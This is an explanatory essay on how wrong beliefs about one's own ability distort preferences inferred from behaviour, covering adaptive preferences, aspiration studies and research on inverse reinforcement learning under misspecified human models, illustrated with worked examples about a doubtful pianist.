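Suppose a pianist once valued success with the hard piece at 10. After years of believing that she has only a 30% chance of success, she values it at 4. A researcher who asks about her chances and watches her choices will correctly infer the 4. If lessons then raise her believed chance to 90%, the researcher will predict that she plays the piece 40% of the time. But if her old interest returns along with her confidence, she will play it 99% of the time. The prediction would be wrong because the value of 4, though measured correctly, depended on the belief that the lessons changed.

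*In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many of the wants philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational, and that the test should be how people themselves appraise them. By that test, a pianist with small hands who turns from Liszt to Bach, and is glad of it, has a rational preference for Bach. Elster's concept of adaptive preferences covers only adaptation that happens without the person's awareness, in response to the discomfort of wanting something unreachable. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* treats this as one form of adaptation among several. An observer who sees only the pianist's choices can't tell whether she lost interest in Liszt without realizing why or decided to give him up.

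It is also unclear whether the fox's preference has changed. He may like sweet grapes as much as ever but have persuaded himself that these are sour, which is a false belief about the outcome.

Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent (2020), in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, found something similar in six experiments with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States. In most of them, participants did a practice round of a cognitive test, and the researchers randomly assigned them good or poor feedback. Half were told they were in the bottom 20%, and half that they were in the top 20% (Scientific American, *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*). Participants then predicted how happy they would be with a top score on the real test. Those who had received poor feedback predicted less happiness, but when the researchers gave everyone a top score, both groups were equally happy.

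The poor feedback had therefore made people expect to enjoy success less, but it hadn't reduced how much they enjoyed it. This is a problem for researchers who ask people to suppose that success is certain, since someone who has recently failed may still undervalue it. The main exception was people with a strong drive to achieve, who correctly predicted that a big improvement would please them. The experiments measured reactions shortly after one disappointing result, so they can't show whether enjoyment fades after years of expecting to fail.

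### When low aspirations confirm themselves

Economists have studied a related process in poverty. Dalton, Ghosal and Mani (2016), in *Poverty and Aspirations Failure*, assume that people judge their final wealth against the wealth they aspire to:

utility = benefit of final wealth + v(proportional gap between final wealth and aspiration) − cost of effort

The function v gives the satisfaction or disappointment of ending above or below the aspiration. People choose their effort as if the aspiration were fixed, but it gradually adjusts to what they achieve. In a stable outcome, they aspire to exactly what their effort brings them.

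Suppose a farmer with wealth of 100 can work hard and reach 200, or take it easy and stay at 100. Leaving aspirations aside, the extra wealth outweighs the effort by 1 unit of utility. If she aspires to 200, the disappointment of falling short would lower her utility by 3, so hard work is better by 4. If she aspires to only 100, and overshooting by so much would feel unpleasant enough to lower her utility by 2, hard work is worse by 1. She then stays at 100, which matches her low aspiration. Her underlying preferences and her knowledge of what hard work would bring can be the same in both cases.

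Dalton and colleagues call a low outcome an aspirations failure when a person would have been better off aiming higher. In their model, rich and poor people have the same preferences and make the same mistake of ignoring how aspirations adjust, but the poor are more prone to low aspirations because the same effort gains them less wealth. An observer who sees a poor farmer make little effort might wrongly conclude that she cares less about wealth than a rich farmer does.

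Raising her aspiration helps in this example only because overshooting is unpleasant. Suppose instead that overshooting would give her 1 unit of satisfaction, but the effort outweighs the benefit of the extra wealth by 2 units. She would take it easy with a low aspiration, but with a high one, fear of a disappointment worth 3 units makes her work hard, and she ends up 2 units worse off. For people in this position, Dalton and colleagues recommend combining higher aspirations with a transfer of wealth. *Aspirations and Inequality* (Genicot and Ray, 2014) describes a different danger. In its theory, aspirations moderately above a person's standard of living encourage investment, but still higher ones may lead to frustration.

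Dalton and colleagues distinguish aspirations, which change how good an outcome feels, from expectations about how likely it is. An experiment in rural Ethiopia shows that the two are hard to change separately in practice.

*The Future in Mind* (Bernard, Dercon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,152 households in 64 villages in the remote district of Doba. In 2010, the researchers randomly assigned households to watch an hour of documentaries about four people from similar communities who had escaped poverty through planning and hard work, to watch an Ethiopian comedy programme, or to watch nothing. Five years later, they found 96% of the households again. Compared with the group that watched nothing, husbands and wives who had seen the documentaries each worked nearly half an hour more a day. Their households spent about 36% more on their children's education, owned 29% more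 in durable goods such as phones and household equipment, and reported one and a half fewer weeks of food shortage in the previous year. Their spending on consumption hadn't changed.

Bernard and colleagues asked people what income, wealth and education for their oldest child they would like to achieve, and what they expected to achieve within ten years. Both were higher among those who had seen the documentaries. The researchers attribute the economic gains to aspirations, partly because they found no change in patience, attitudes to risk or beliefs about the returns to technology. But since expectations rose too, the films may have made people want more, believe more was possible, or both. The aspiration questions don't fully separate wants from beliefs either, because the researchers describe the answers as close to the upper limit of what people believed they could achieve.

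The gains are still good evidence that an hour of film can change people's behavior for years, at least where film is a novelty. Most people in Doba watched television about once a year, if ever, so the same documentaries might have much less effect where people watch more often.

### When fear sounds like inability

Wants can also affect what people say about their abilities. Liao and Holz (2025), in *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality*, asked eight people to imagine a sturdy, narrow plank between two buildings, with $100 at the far end and a safety net below. All eight said they could cross it. They then imagined the same plank without the net, above a drop of several hundred feet. Five now said they could not cross, and three said they could but would choose not to.

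Liao and Holz interpret this as a change in what crossing was worth, since the plank was the same. On that reading, five people said "could not" when they meant "would not". But fear can make people shake, so some of the five may have correctly judged that they would be more likely to fall. Asking for a percentage chance of crossing might have helped to separate the two explanations.

Eight people can show only that some people answer this way. Even if they had been a random sample, the share of the public who would switch to "could not" might be anywhere from about a quarter to nine in ten. All eight were also between 25 and 30, and they answered without standing on a plank.

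If the pattern is common, it matters for research that relies on people's stated chances of success. Suppose a researcher takes "could not" to mean a chance close to zero. That alone explains why the person refuses to cross for $100, so the researcher will find no sign that they mind the drop, even though fear of it influenced their answer about ability.

### Which wants should count?

If wants depend on beliefs, anyone who hopes to help people get what they want has to decide which wants to serve. The doubtful pianist from the earlier examples is an easy case. She values success at 10, so correcting her beliefs helps her get something she already wants. It is harder to know how to help the pianist whose interest has fallen from 10 to 4 but would return to 10 if she knew what lessons could do for her. A teacher can choose pieces to suit the want she has now or the one she would have if her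 beliefs were accurate.

A teacher might go by her present want because it is the only one she has. Her informed want is someone else's guess, and a teacher who acts on it may push her towards the teacher's own ambitions. Losing interest may also have been good for her. According to Nautilus' *The Surprising Benefits of Giving Up*, a review of 235 studies concluded that adjusting goals in response to difficulties is often better than persisting.

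The case for serving her informed want is that her present want rests on a mistake, and serving it will preserve the mistake. If a teacher gives her only easy pieces, she will never discover what she can do, and her continued lack of interest will then seem to justify the easy pieces. Elster's fox is in the same position. The experiments on failure also suggest that people may greatly enjoy a success they had talked themselves out of wanting.

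The second argument is stronger when the mistake is clear and easy to correct, but the teacher still isn't entitled to assume what the pianist would want once it is corrected. The teacher can tell her what lessons are likely to achieve and ask her again what she wants. If she still prefers the easy pieces, her preference no longer depends on the error.

Even accurate information about ability can do harm. The pianist who on Sunday was planning to practise would have practised less, on average, if she had learned the truth about her chances from a test. Köszegi's pianist could lose a good opinion of herself that she valued for its own sake. Both might reasonably prefer not to know, so a teacher should ask whether they want the information before giving it.

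## How wrong are the inferred preferences when ability is ignored?

A program that infers a pianist's preferences only by watching her can't ask what she expects of herself, as a teacher could, so it has to assume something about her chances of success. In simple cases, we can calculate how much a wrong assumption distorts the inferred preferences.

The doubtful pianist acts on p × u, her believed chance of success times the value she puts on it. Suppose a learner, whether a person or a program, has worked out this product from how often she plays the hard piece, and assumes that her chance is q. Dividing the product by q gives:

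inferred value = true value × believed ability / assumed ability

Suppose a pianist values success at 10 and gives herself a 30% chance. A learner that assumes she gives herself an 80% chance will infer a value of 10 × 0.3 / 0.8 = 3.75, and so conclude that she cares much less about succeeding than she does. In general, the learner will underestimate how much people want something when they are underconfident, and overestimate it when they are overconfident.

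The error depends on the ratio between the chance of success a person believes they have and the chance the learner assumes, so the same gap causes a larger error when the chances are small. If the person believes the chance is 90% and the learner assumes 80%, the inferred preference is too strong by an eighth, but if the person believes 20% and the learner assumes 10%, it is twice as strong as it should be.

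If someone underrates herself by the same proportion at everything, her inferred preferences all seem weaker by the same proportion, and their order doesn't change. But confidence is rarely that uniform. In Moore and Healy's study, students overestimated their scores on hard quizzes and underestimated them on easy ones. If people judge their chances of success in the same way, a learner that assumes their beliefs are accurate will overestimate how much they like difficult things.

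The formula also sets the value of failure to zero. If the pianist minds failing, the same ratio applies to the gap in value between success and failure. Suppose success is worth 10 to her and failure −10, a gap of 20. A learner given the correct value for failure but assuming an 80% chance of success will infer a gap of 7.5. It will therefore value success at −2.5, as though success were bad for her.

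### Good predictions from the wrong preferences

The learner that assigns the hard piece a value of 3.75 still correctly predicts how often the pianist will play it, so watching more recitals would never reveal the mistake.

In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans argue that this is a general danger. They imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will be right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a few small errors about how the person plans would lower its accuracy below 99%. Choosing the model that predicts best may therefore mean choosing the wrong one. The mistake matters once a shortcut to the goal appears, because the wrong model will predict that the person carries on with the boring work.

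Steinhardt and Evans call it reasonable to object that a person working towards a goal does the boring task in a way that reveals the goal, so the correct model should predict the details of their behaviour better. But they point to language research, where models that treated a sentence as little more than a string of words predicted the next word better than models based on the trees of nested phrases that linguists use to describe sentences.

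More data can also increase a learner's confidence in a wrong answer. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumed she was rational apart from some noise became very confident that she didn't care about the task, whereas a learner that allowed for procrastination never became very confident of this.

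Steinhardt and Evans give another example, in which a person doubts his ability to succeed. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone, perhaps because he is sure he would relapse. Suppose being free of cigarettes is worth 10 to him, the treatment takes effort worth 1, and he thinks he has a 5% chance of success. The expected benefit of trying is only 0.5, which is less than the effort, so he doesn't try. A learner that treats success as certain will infer that he values being free of cigarettes at less than 1. The theory that Bob likes smoking predicts his choices in a wide range of situations, so Steinhardt and Evans think standard IRL would not find his real values even with unlimited data. People can often tell addiction from enjoyment, but they draw on their own experience of addiction as well as on Bob's behavior.

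Sometimes a wrong model does fit badly enough for the error to be noticeable. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with their simulated driver who ignores ice, giving a standard IRL method the driver's true rewards and letting it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust for noise and impatience. The best fit was still poor. The original driver crossed two patches of ice between traffic cones about equally often, while the fitted one mostly avoided the second patch and sometimes never reached the destination. But Banerjee and colleagues had looked for a scenario in which IRL would fail like this, and the method could add only a couple of kinds of reward, whereas a learner with more freedom to invent rewards can fit almost anything.

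### Do small mistakes stay small?

No model of a person will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how errors in the model affect errors in the inferred reward. They measured the first kind of error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what a person does and what the learner's model would predict for someone with that person's true reward:

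divergence = sum over actions of (actual frequency) × log(actual frequency / predicted frequency)

The divergence is zero if the two match. In tasks with many steps, Hong and colleagues average it over the situations that the person actually gets into. For the doubtful pianist, who values success at 10 and plays the hard piece 27% of the time, it works out as follows:

| Chance the learner assumes | Predicted frequency of the hard piece, given her true reward | Divergence | Value the learner infers |
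|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 38% | 0.03 | 8.57 |
| 50% | 73% | 0.46 | 6 |
| 80% | 98% | 2.36 | 3.75 |

Hong and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the squared error in the inferred reward is on average no more than a fixed multiple of the divergence. This is because a learner picks the reward that best fits the behaviour. If the true reward fits almost as well, and the fit gets steadily worse with distance from the best-fitting reward, the two rewards must be close. Since the limit applies to the squared error, a learner has to cut the divergence to a hundredth to cut the guaranteed error to a tenth.

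One condition is that a single reward fits best. Another, called strong log-concavity, is roughly that the fit worsens steeply enough in every direction from that reward. Strong log-concavity can fail even in simple problems. Hong and colleagues describe a walker on a three-by-three grid for whom going up is best when a certain reward is low or high, but not when it is in between. Seeing the walker go up would then be consistent with two separate ranges of that reward.

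Without these conditions, a tiny modelling error can make the inferred preferences badly wrong. Suppose a person picks a point between 0 and 1 and prefers points near 0, but wildly overrates the points in a tiny interval next to 1. The interval can be so small that the person hardly ever picks a point in it. But if the learner sees one such choice and its model leaves out this error, it will infer that the person wants points near 1. Hong and colleagues proved that a case like this exists for any set of observed choices, provided that the actions vary continuously. They consider it unlikely in practice, because the person's errors have to fall exactly on the choices that the learner sees.

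They also proved that, when the false beliefs are about what actions lead to, the divergence is at most a constant times the largest error in the believed probabilities. But the constant can be enormous. It is 75,000 in the grid experiments described below, so the bound would allow a divergence of up to 1,500 if the chance of slipping were misjudged by one percentage point, compared with 2.36 in the worst row of the pianist's table. The bound is therefore little help in predicting how large the errors will be, and the experiments are better evidence.

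### Slippery grids and moon landings

Hong and colleagues simulated people crossing three small grids. Each person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or carry on past pools of lava to a goal worth 3. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time, but the simulated people underestimated this risk. The more they underestimated it, the more they favoured the distant goal over the safe waypoint. The learner had to infer the value of the goal, and it assumed that the simulated people knew the true risk.

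The error in the inferred value grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally, and small divergences led to small errors. The divergence also predicted the error better than the size of the false belief did. In one grid, the reward error rose especially fast as people's beliefs became less accurate, but the divergence did too.

These results are encouraging, but the design limited how large the error could be. Overconfidence should make the goal look more valuable than it is, and the learner considered only values between 1 and 4. Since the true value was 3, the learner could overestimate it by at most 1, which may partly explain why the error grew so slowly.

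The researchers also used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the player was trying to land. Simulated pilots who misjudged the power of their thrusters, or who were still learning to fly, produced the same pattern as the people on the grids.

Ten real people then played a simplified version. They tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. A learner that modeled them as near-perfect pilots would infer the wrong landing site. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the ten players, and gradually changed the learner's model from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. As the model came closer to how people really flew, the inferred landing site became more accurate, with no sudden jumps. The learner was bound to do well at the end, when its model was the imitation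 itself, but partial improvements to the model helped too.

Calculating the divergence requires the true reward, which nobody knows outside an experiment. A learner watching a real pianist therefore cannot tell how far off its inferences are.

### No guarantee, however small the mistake

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which mistakes a learner can make and still be guaranteed to infer a good reward. They counted an inferred reward as good if it ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true reward, or at least agrees with it about which policies are best.

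A learner that assumes perfect choices has no such assurance if it is wrong in any way, but one that uses the softmax model can be wrong about the temperature and still get the whole ranking right. This is because a different amount of noise only multiplies the reward by a constant, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes. The softmax learner will still identify the best policies as long as the person chooses the best action most often in every situation. The doubtful pianist breaks this condition if she would really succeed at the hard piece nine times in ten, because the hard piece is then the better choice but she usually plays the easy one.

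Under any of the standard models, even a tiny mistake about what the person believes will follow from an action can make the inferred preferences badly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) found this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, although in 2022 they had presumed that nearly correct assumptions about the person's beliefs would still give a nearly correct ranking. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies identically, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the probabilities the person believes, the reward it infers is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one.

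The pianist shows how this can happen. Her choices reveal only that a 30% chance of success and a 70% chance of failure are together worth 3 to her. Success might be worth 10 and failure 0, or success might be worth 710 and failure −300, since 0.3 × 710 − 0.7 × 300 is also 3. With the higher stakes, a 31% chance of success would make the hard piece worth 13.1, and she would much prefer it to the easy one. But suppose a learner sees her mostly choose the easy piece and wrongly assumes she believes her chance is 31%. It will conclude that she prefers the easy piece at those odds, so an error of one percentage point reverses the inferred order.

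In an example from Skalse and Abate, two people walk on a slippery grid, where someone who tries to go right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One walker gains 1 from any of these moves, while the other loses 1 by moving straight right and gains 2 from either diagonal. Trying to go right is worth 1 on average to both, so they behave identically. If the learner thinks the floor isn't slippery, it will infer that both like moving straight right, even though the second walker dislikes it.

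### Why the two results differ

Both sets of theorems are correct, but they make different assumptions about rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the behaviour best. In their grids, the learner already knew that lava was worth 0 and the waypoint 1, so it had only one number to find. If we tell the learner that failure is worth nothing to the pianist, mistaking 30% for 31% leads it to infer that success is worth 9.68 instead of 10. Skalse and Abate allow any combination of rewards for success and failure, including 710 and −300, and a single bad combination rules out a guarantee. They acknowledge that this is a worst-case standard, and that a learner may avoid the problem if it can exclude such rewards in advance.

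Excluding some reward functions is safe only if the true one is not among them. Suppose a pianist values success at 10 and failure at −5. Even a learner that correctly puts her believed chance of success at 30% will infer that she values success at −1.67 if it assumes she values failure at 0.

The researchers also measure errors differently. Hong and colleagues use the numerical distance between the inferred and true rewards. Skalse and Abate criticise this measure because it can be large when the error is harmless and small when the error is serious. If a machine choosing a piece for the pianist infers that the hard piece is worth 3.75 instead of 10, the numerical error is large, but the machine will still choose correctly if the easy piece is worth 2. If the easy piece is worth 4, inferring 3.9 for the hard piece instead of 4.1 is a tiny error, but it makes the machine choose the wrong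 piece.

Skalse and Abate's warning is more relevant to a learner with little prior knowledge of what a person might want. Such a learner cannot assume that a nearly correct view of the person's confidence will give nearly correct preferences. When most of the rewards are known and only one or two are in doubt, as in the grids, Hong and colleagues' results give good reason to think that a better model of the person's beliefs will help.

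### What a known bias can reveal

A bias can help the learner infer preferences if the learner knows about it. Suppose a pianist has a 20% chance of success with the hard piece and always chooses whichever piece she thinks is better. The learner knows that the easy piece is worth 4 to her and that success with the hard one is worth either 6 or 16. If she judges her chance correctly, the hard piece is worth 1.2 or 3.2, so she plays the easy one in both cases and her choice doesn't show how much she values success. If she thinks her chance is 50%, the hard piece is worth 3 or 8 to her, so she plays it only if success is worth 16. But the learner has to know that she believes 50%. If it assumes 20% and sees her play the hard piece, it will conclude that success is worth more than 20 to her.

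Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect in simulations. In one, a person stands on slippery ice near a hole, with one reward above and another below. Falling into the hole is penalized, so a rational person moves away from it whichever reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can tell which one it is.

An optimist in this model overestimates the chance of getting what they want. They multiply the true probability of each outcome by an exponential function of its value, then rescale the results to add up to one. At the strength that Chan and colleagues used for the person on the ice, someone with a 30% chance of an outcome worth 1 and a 70% chance of an outcome worth 0 would put the first chance at 91%. The optimist's beliefs therefore depend on what they want, which is part of why their behaviour reveals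 so much about their preferences.

Chan and colleagues also generated 20 random environments and measured how much probability a learner gave to the true reward after watching a simulated person. When the learner saw 30 steps of behaviour, optimists were the most informative. All but one of the kinds of bias they tried could be more informative than perfect rationality, if the bias had the right strength and the learner modelled it correctly. But a bias can also make choices less informative. If success were worth either 10 or 25 to the pianist with a 20% chance, her choice would reveal which value was right if her beliefs were accurate. If she believed her chance was 50%, she would play the hard piece in both cases.

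When the learner instead treated biased people as rational apart from softmax noise, the results could be worse than if it had kept its initial guess. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues, because their reassurance applies to small modelling errors and the people in these simulations were often far from rational.

All of this evidence comes from simulated people who each had one bias of fixed strength. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling human error also assumes that people's behaviour stays the same over time. A real pianist may gain confidence while the learner is observing her, so a model that was right in her first month would be wrong by her sixth.

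Even so, the learner may not need to know the exact strength of a bias. In many of the simulations by Chan and colleagues, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. The ratio formula gives a similar result for the doubtful pianist. If the learner models her as underconfident but puts her believed chance of success at 40% instead of 30%, it will infer that success is worth 7.5 to her. That is still too low, but it is above the 4 she gets from the easy piece, so a machine that can play both pieces perfectly would choose the right one for her.

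## How can a learner infer what a demonstrator believes their actions will do?

Even a rough idea of how a pianist misjudges herself helps a learner, and several research groups have tried to infer such misjudgements from behaviour. They assume that people choose well, or nearly well, given what they expect each action to do, and look for the expectations that best explain the observed behaviour. In effect, they replace the true transition probabilities in IRL with the person's internal dynamics, and treat both those dynamics and the reward as unknown.

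Inferring these beliefs adds unknowns to a problem that already had too many, so every method also needs information or assumptions from outside the behaviour, and the methods differ mainly in which ones they use.

### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out a very general version of the problem. The learner must work out what the demonstrator wants, what the demonstrator believes each action will do, and what each action really does. Their method rates any combination of answers by how probable it makes the recorded behaviour:

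likelihood = product over all steps of π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

Here π(a | s) is the softmax probability of the action taken, which depends on the demonstrator's reward and beliefs, and P(s′ | s, a) is the true probability of what happened next. The method starts with a guess based on how often each action led to each result, then repeatedly adjusts the unknown numbers to make the record more probable. Adjusting the reward and beliefs this way raises the scores of the actions the demonstrator took relative to the alternatives. A belief about one step also affects the value of every step that might lead to it, so the method recalculates all the scores after each adjustment.

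The formula also shows why this isn't enough by itself. Suppose the doubtful pianist gets through the hard piece nine times in ten. Her successes affect only the second factor, so the learner can infer from them that her actual chance is 90%, but not what she believes it to be. The learner has to infer her belief from her choices, but these affect only the first factor, where her confidence can't be separated from how much she values success.

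In their experiment, Herman and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the demonstrator knew the true dynamics. A simulated traveller crossed a landscape taken from a satellite image. Moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground but only 30% of the time in forest, so the traveller had to weigh short cuts through the trees against longer, more reliable routes. The learner estimated 45 numbers describing the terrain, as well as how much the traveller valued roads and the destination. It needed far fewer demonstrations than two earlier methods to get good estimates, and those estimates worked better in a second landscape.

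The method did better because an expert's choices contain information about the world. A traveller who keeps going round the forest shows that it is hard to cross, even if the learner has hardly ever seen anyone try. But this reasoning only works if the traveller is right about the forest, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can detect false beliefs.

### Starting with tasks whose goals are known

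Reddy and colleagues infer a person's beliefs before inferring unknown wants. Like the tennis researchers, they first watch the person do tasks whose goals the learner already knows. They then use the inferred beliefs to interpret the person's behaviour on other tasks.

Suppose a pianist gets 4 marks in a music exam for playing an easy piece. A hard piece earns her 10 marks if she gets through it and none if she doesn't. She cares only about marks, each worth one unit of utility. If she chooses the hard piece in 27% of her exams, the softmax rule gives 10p − 4 = −1, where p is the chance of success she believes she has, so p is 30%. Later she plays at festivals, where the easy piece is still worth 4 to her but the learner doesn't know how much she values succeeding at the hard one. If she plays the hard piece half the time, then 0.3 × u = 4, so success is worth 13.3 to her. If the learner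 used her actual chance of success, 90%, it would infer a value of only 4.4.

For sequences of actions, the method calculates the Q scores in the usual way, but with the probabilities that the person believes. It adds a formula for the value of being in a situation to someone who will choose there by the softmax rule:

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

Under this formula, having the choice between two pieces that score 4 and 3 is worth 4.3. Researchers call this formula, together with the one for Q, the soft Bellman equation. The method looks for the beliefs and scores that make the person's actions as probable as possible, while requiring the scores to follow from the beliefs and the known rewards. In practice, it allows small violations of the equation but penalises them by their squared size.

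A single task is not enough to infer a person's beliefs, even when the goal is known. If a sailor is heading for a harbour, the learner could explain anything she does by assuming she thinks every turn of the wheel leads there. That explanation fails once she heads for a different harbour, because her beliefs about the wheel should be the same on both trips. The method therefore uses several tasks and assumes that the person's beliefs don't change between them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the beliefs to outcomes that some available action could really produce, which suits a person who has mixed up two buttons.

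They tested the method on simulated users who were navigating a seven-by-seven grid but had mixed up the controls, so that pressing "left" might move them down. The estimated beliefs were more accurate when there were more tasks, and when the user had the same wrong idea everywhere rather than one that varied from square to square. In another simulation, a user steering a dot towards a target believed that the arrow keys set its speed directly, when they actually made it accelerate and it kept drifting. The method recovered that belief.

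Reddy and colleagues then used the estimated beliefs to infer unknown rewards from the users with mixed-up controls. Standard IRL failed to learn what these users wanted when it assumed that they understood the controls. When given the estimated beliefs, standard IRL learned accurate rewards. A version of Herman and colleagues' method that estimated rewards and false beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method, which suggests that the tasks with known goals helped a lot.

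### Twelve people and a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander. Each person played 45 rounds alone and 45 with a computer's assistance, and the order varied. The game had nine possible landing sites, which were the tasks with known goals. Its physics depended on seven settings, including engine power and game speed. The method searched 100 random combinations of these settings for those under which people's play would have been closest to optimal.

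It found that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. The assistant therefore calculated where each key press would have taken the spacecraft in the slower game, and fired whichever thruster would take it there in the real one. With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. They also went from 18 actions a minute to 84.

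The assistant worked, but that doesn't prove that the players had false beliefs. They may have known exactly how fast the spacecraft would fall but been unable to react in time. They would then have made similar mistakes, and the assistant, which reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, would have helped by giving them more time to react. Reddy and colleagues also point out that people who know how something works may still plan with a simplified version of it, because that takes less thought.

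The study also provides little evidence about differences between people. Each player's assistant had learned from the play of all the previous participants, and the researchers got the same result when they later fitted the model to each person's own play. Everyone seemed to share the mistake they found, whereas the doubtful and lukewarm pianists are hard to tell apart because their beliefs differ. Reddy and colleagues also did not test whether the method could infer what real people wanted; they tried this only with simulated users.

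### When people misjudge a robot

People can also teach a robot by rating what it does. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids a living room because it would slip and get stuck on the hardwood floor. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for leaving the room dirty. If the robot assumes she understands its limits, it may conclude she wants it to go in and get stuck.

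The method assumes that people rate a robot by comparing its behaviour with what they would have expected it to do. The expected behaviour depends on what they want and what they think the robot can do. The rating is the highest possible rating multiplied by the geometric mean of the probabilities the person would have given to the robot's moves. For example, if the robot makes two moves to which a person would have given probabilities of 90% and 40%, the geometric mean is 60%, so she gives it 6 out of 10.

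The learner starts with an accurate model of what the robot's actions do, a range of plausible rewards, and a range of plausible beliefs for the rater. It then adjusts the rewards and beliefs until they fit the ratings. Gong and Zhang tried this with simulated raters who thought, for example, that the robot's "up" and "down" commands were reversed. A rater with this belief who wants the robot to go up approves when it chooses "down". In the middle of a room, she gives the same ratings as someone who understands the commands and wants the robot to go down. The learner can tell these two raters apart only from its initial assumptions about what is plausible, or from ratings in places where the two would disagree, such as the edge of the room.

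They also ran a study in which real people formed wrong ideas about a coffee-delivery robot from its appearance. The method recovered people's true preferences, while methods that assumed their beliefs were accurate could infer the opposite. This is good evidence that false beliefs can reverse inferred preferences, though the result depends on the formula roughly matching how people rate robots.

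### Letting several explanations compete

A learner can consider many explanations of a person's choices at once. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), the learner assigns a probability to every combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise, then updates these probabilities as it watches the person choose.

In one of their examples, a man walks to a vegetarian café by a long route that passes a closed noodle shop. He may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. Or he may have been avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route, where he knew he would give in to temptation. The inferences about his beliefs and his wants depend on each other. If he was sure the noodle shop was open, the walk suggests that he likes noodles a lot. If he knew it was closed, the walk is no evidence of whether he likes them.

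When the researchers asked 40 people to explain this walk, their three most common explanations were also the three the model ranked highest. In another experiment, 50 people saw someone choose a doughnut shop twice and the café once, and 54% inferred that he preferred the café. The model put the probability at 59%, because it also took his efforts to avoid temptation into account. These experiments show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but they can't show that either are right, because the man in the examples is fictional.

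The method covers only the beliefs and biases that the researchers have included, and its conclusions may depend heavily on the initial probabilities. The two pianists are an extreme case. If a learner starts by assigning a 75% probability that someone who plays the hard piece 27% of the time lacks confidence, that probability will still be 75% after ten thousand recitals, because both explanations predict the same behaviour. But the learner's estimate will at least reflect this uncertainty, unlike that of a learner that assumes accurate beliefs.

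### Rational animals with mistaken beliefs

Neuroscientists face the same problem with animals, which can't tell anyone what they expect. *Inverse rational control* treats an animal as doing its best under assumptions about the world that may be wrong. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applied the idea to foraging, to infer an animal's assumptions, its changing beliefs, and the rewards and costs that matter to it. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) extended it to continuous movement in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*. They describe behaviour that is best only under mistaken assumptions as "rational but not optimal".

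Their method first trains a neural network to act as well as possible under any combination of settings for how movement works, how noisy the senses are and what is rewarding. The researchers then search for the settings under which the network's behaviour best matches the animal's. They can see where the animal is but not what it perceives, so they average over many simulations of what it might perceive. In a simulation of "catching fireflies", a steering task that neuroscientists use with animals, the method recovered the settings of artificial agents.

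To separate beliefs from rewards, Kwon and colleagues assume that they know the general form of the task and need to find only a limited number of settings. They also assume that the animal chooses perfectly given its beliefs. Although the method is designed to find mistaken beliefs, its model uses the same setting for how noisy the animal's senses are and how noisy the animal thinks they are. An animal that overestimated its own competence by trusting its eyesight too much would therefore violate the model's assumptions.

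### Learning the bias from data

All these methods specify in advance what kind of mistake a person can make. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this by training a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator turns rewards into behaviour. They then searched for the reward that would make the network behave like the demonstrator.

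They tried two ways of training the network. In one, it learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards before inferring the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other, it had no known rewards, so the researchers first trained it to plan perfectly, then let it adjust its planning and the inferred rewards together to fit the demonstrator. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator. Overconfident ones thought the most likely result of a move was more likely than it was, and underconfident ones thought it was less likely.

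The table shows how much reward a perfect planner would collect by using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the most it could have collected:

| Demonstrator | Network assumes perfect choices | Network assumes softmax choices | Network learns from known rewards | Network starts from perfect planning and adjusts | Exact calculation assuming perfect choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
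| Overconfident | 88% | 71% | 82% | 87% | 98% |
| Underconfident | 88% | 75% | 87% | 89% | 99% |
| Overconfident, with softmax noise | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% | 9% |
| Underconfident, with softmax noise | 87% | 91% | 91% | 92% | 92% |
| Average of all 12 kinds | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

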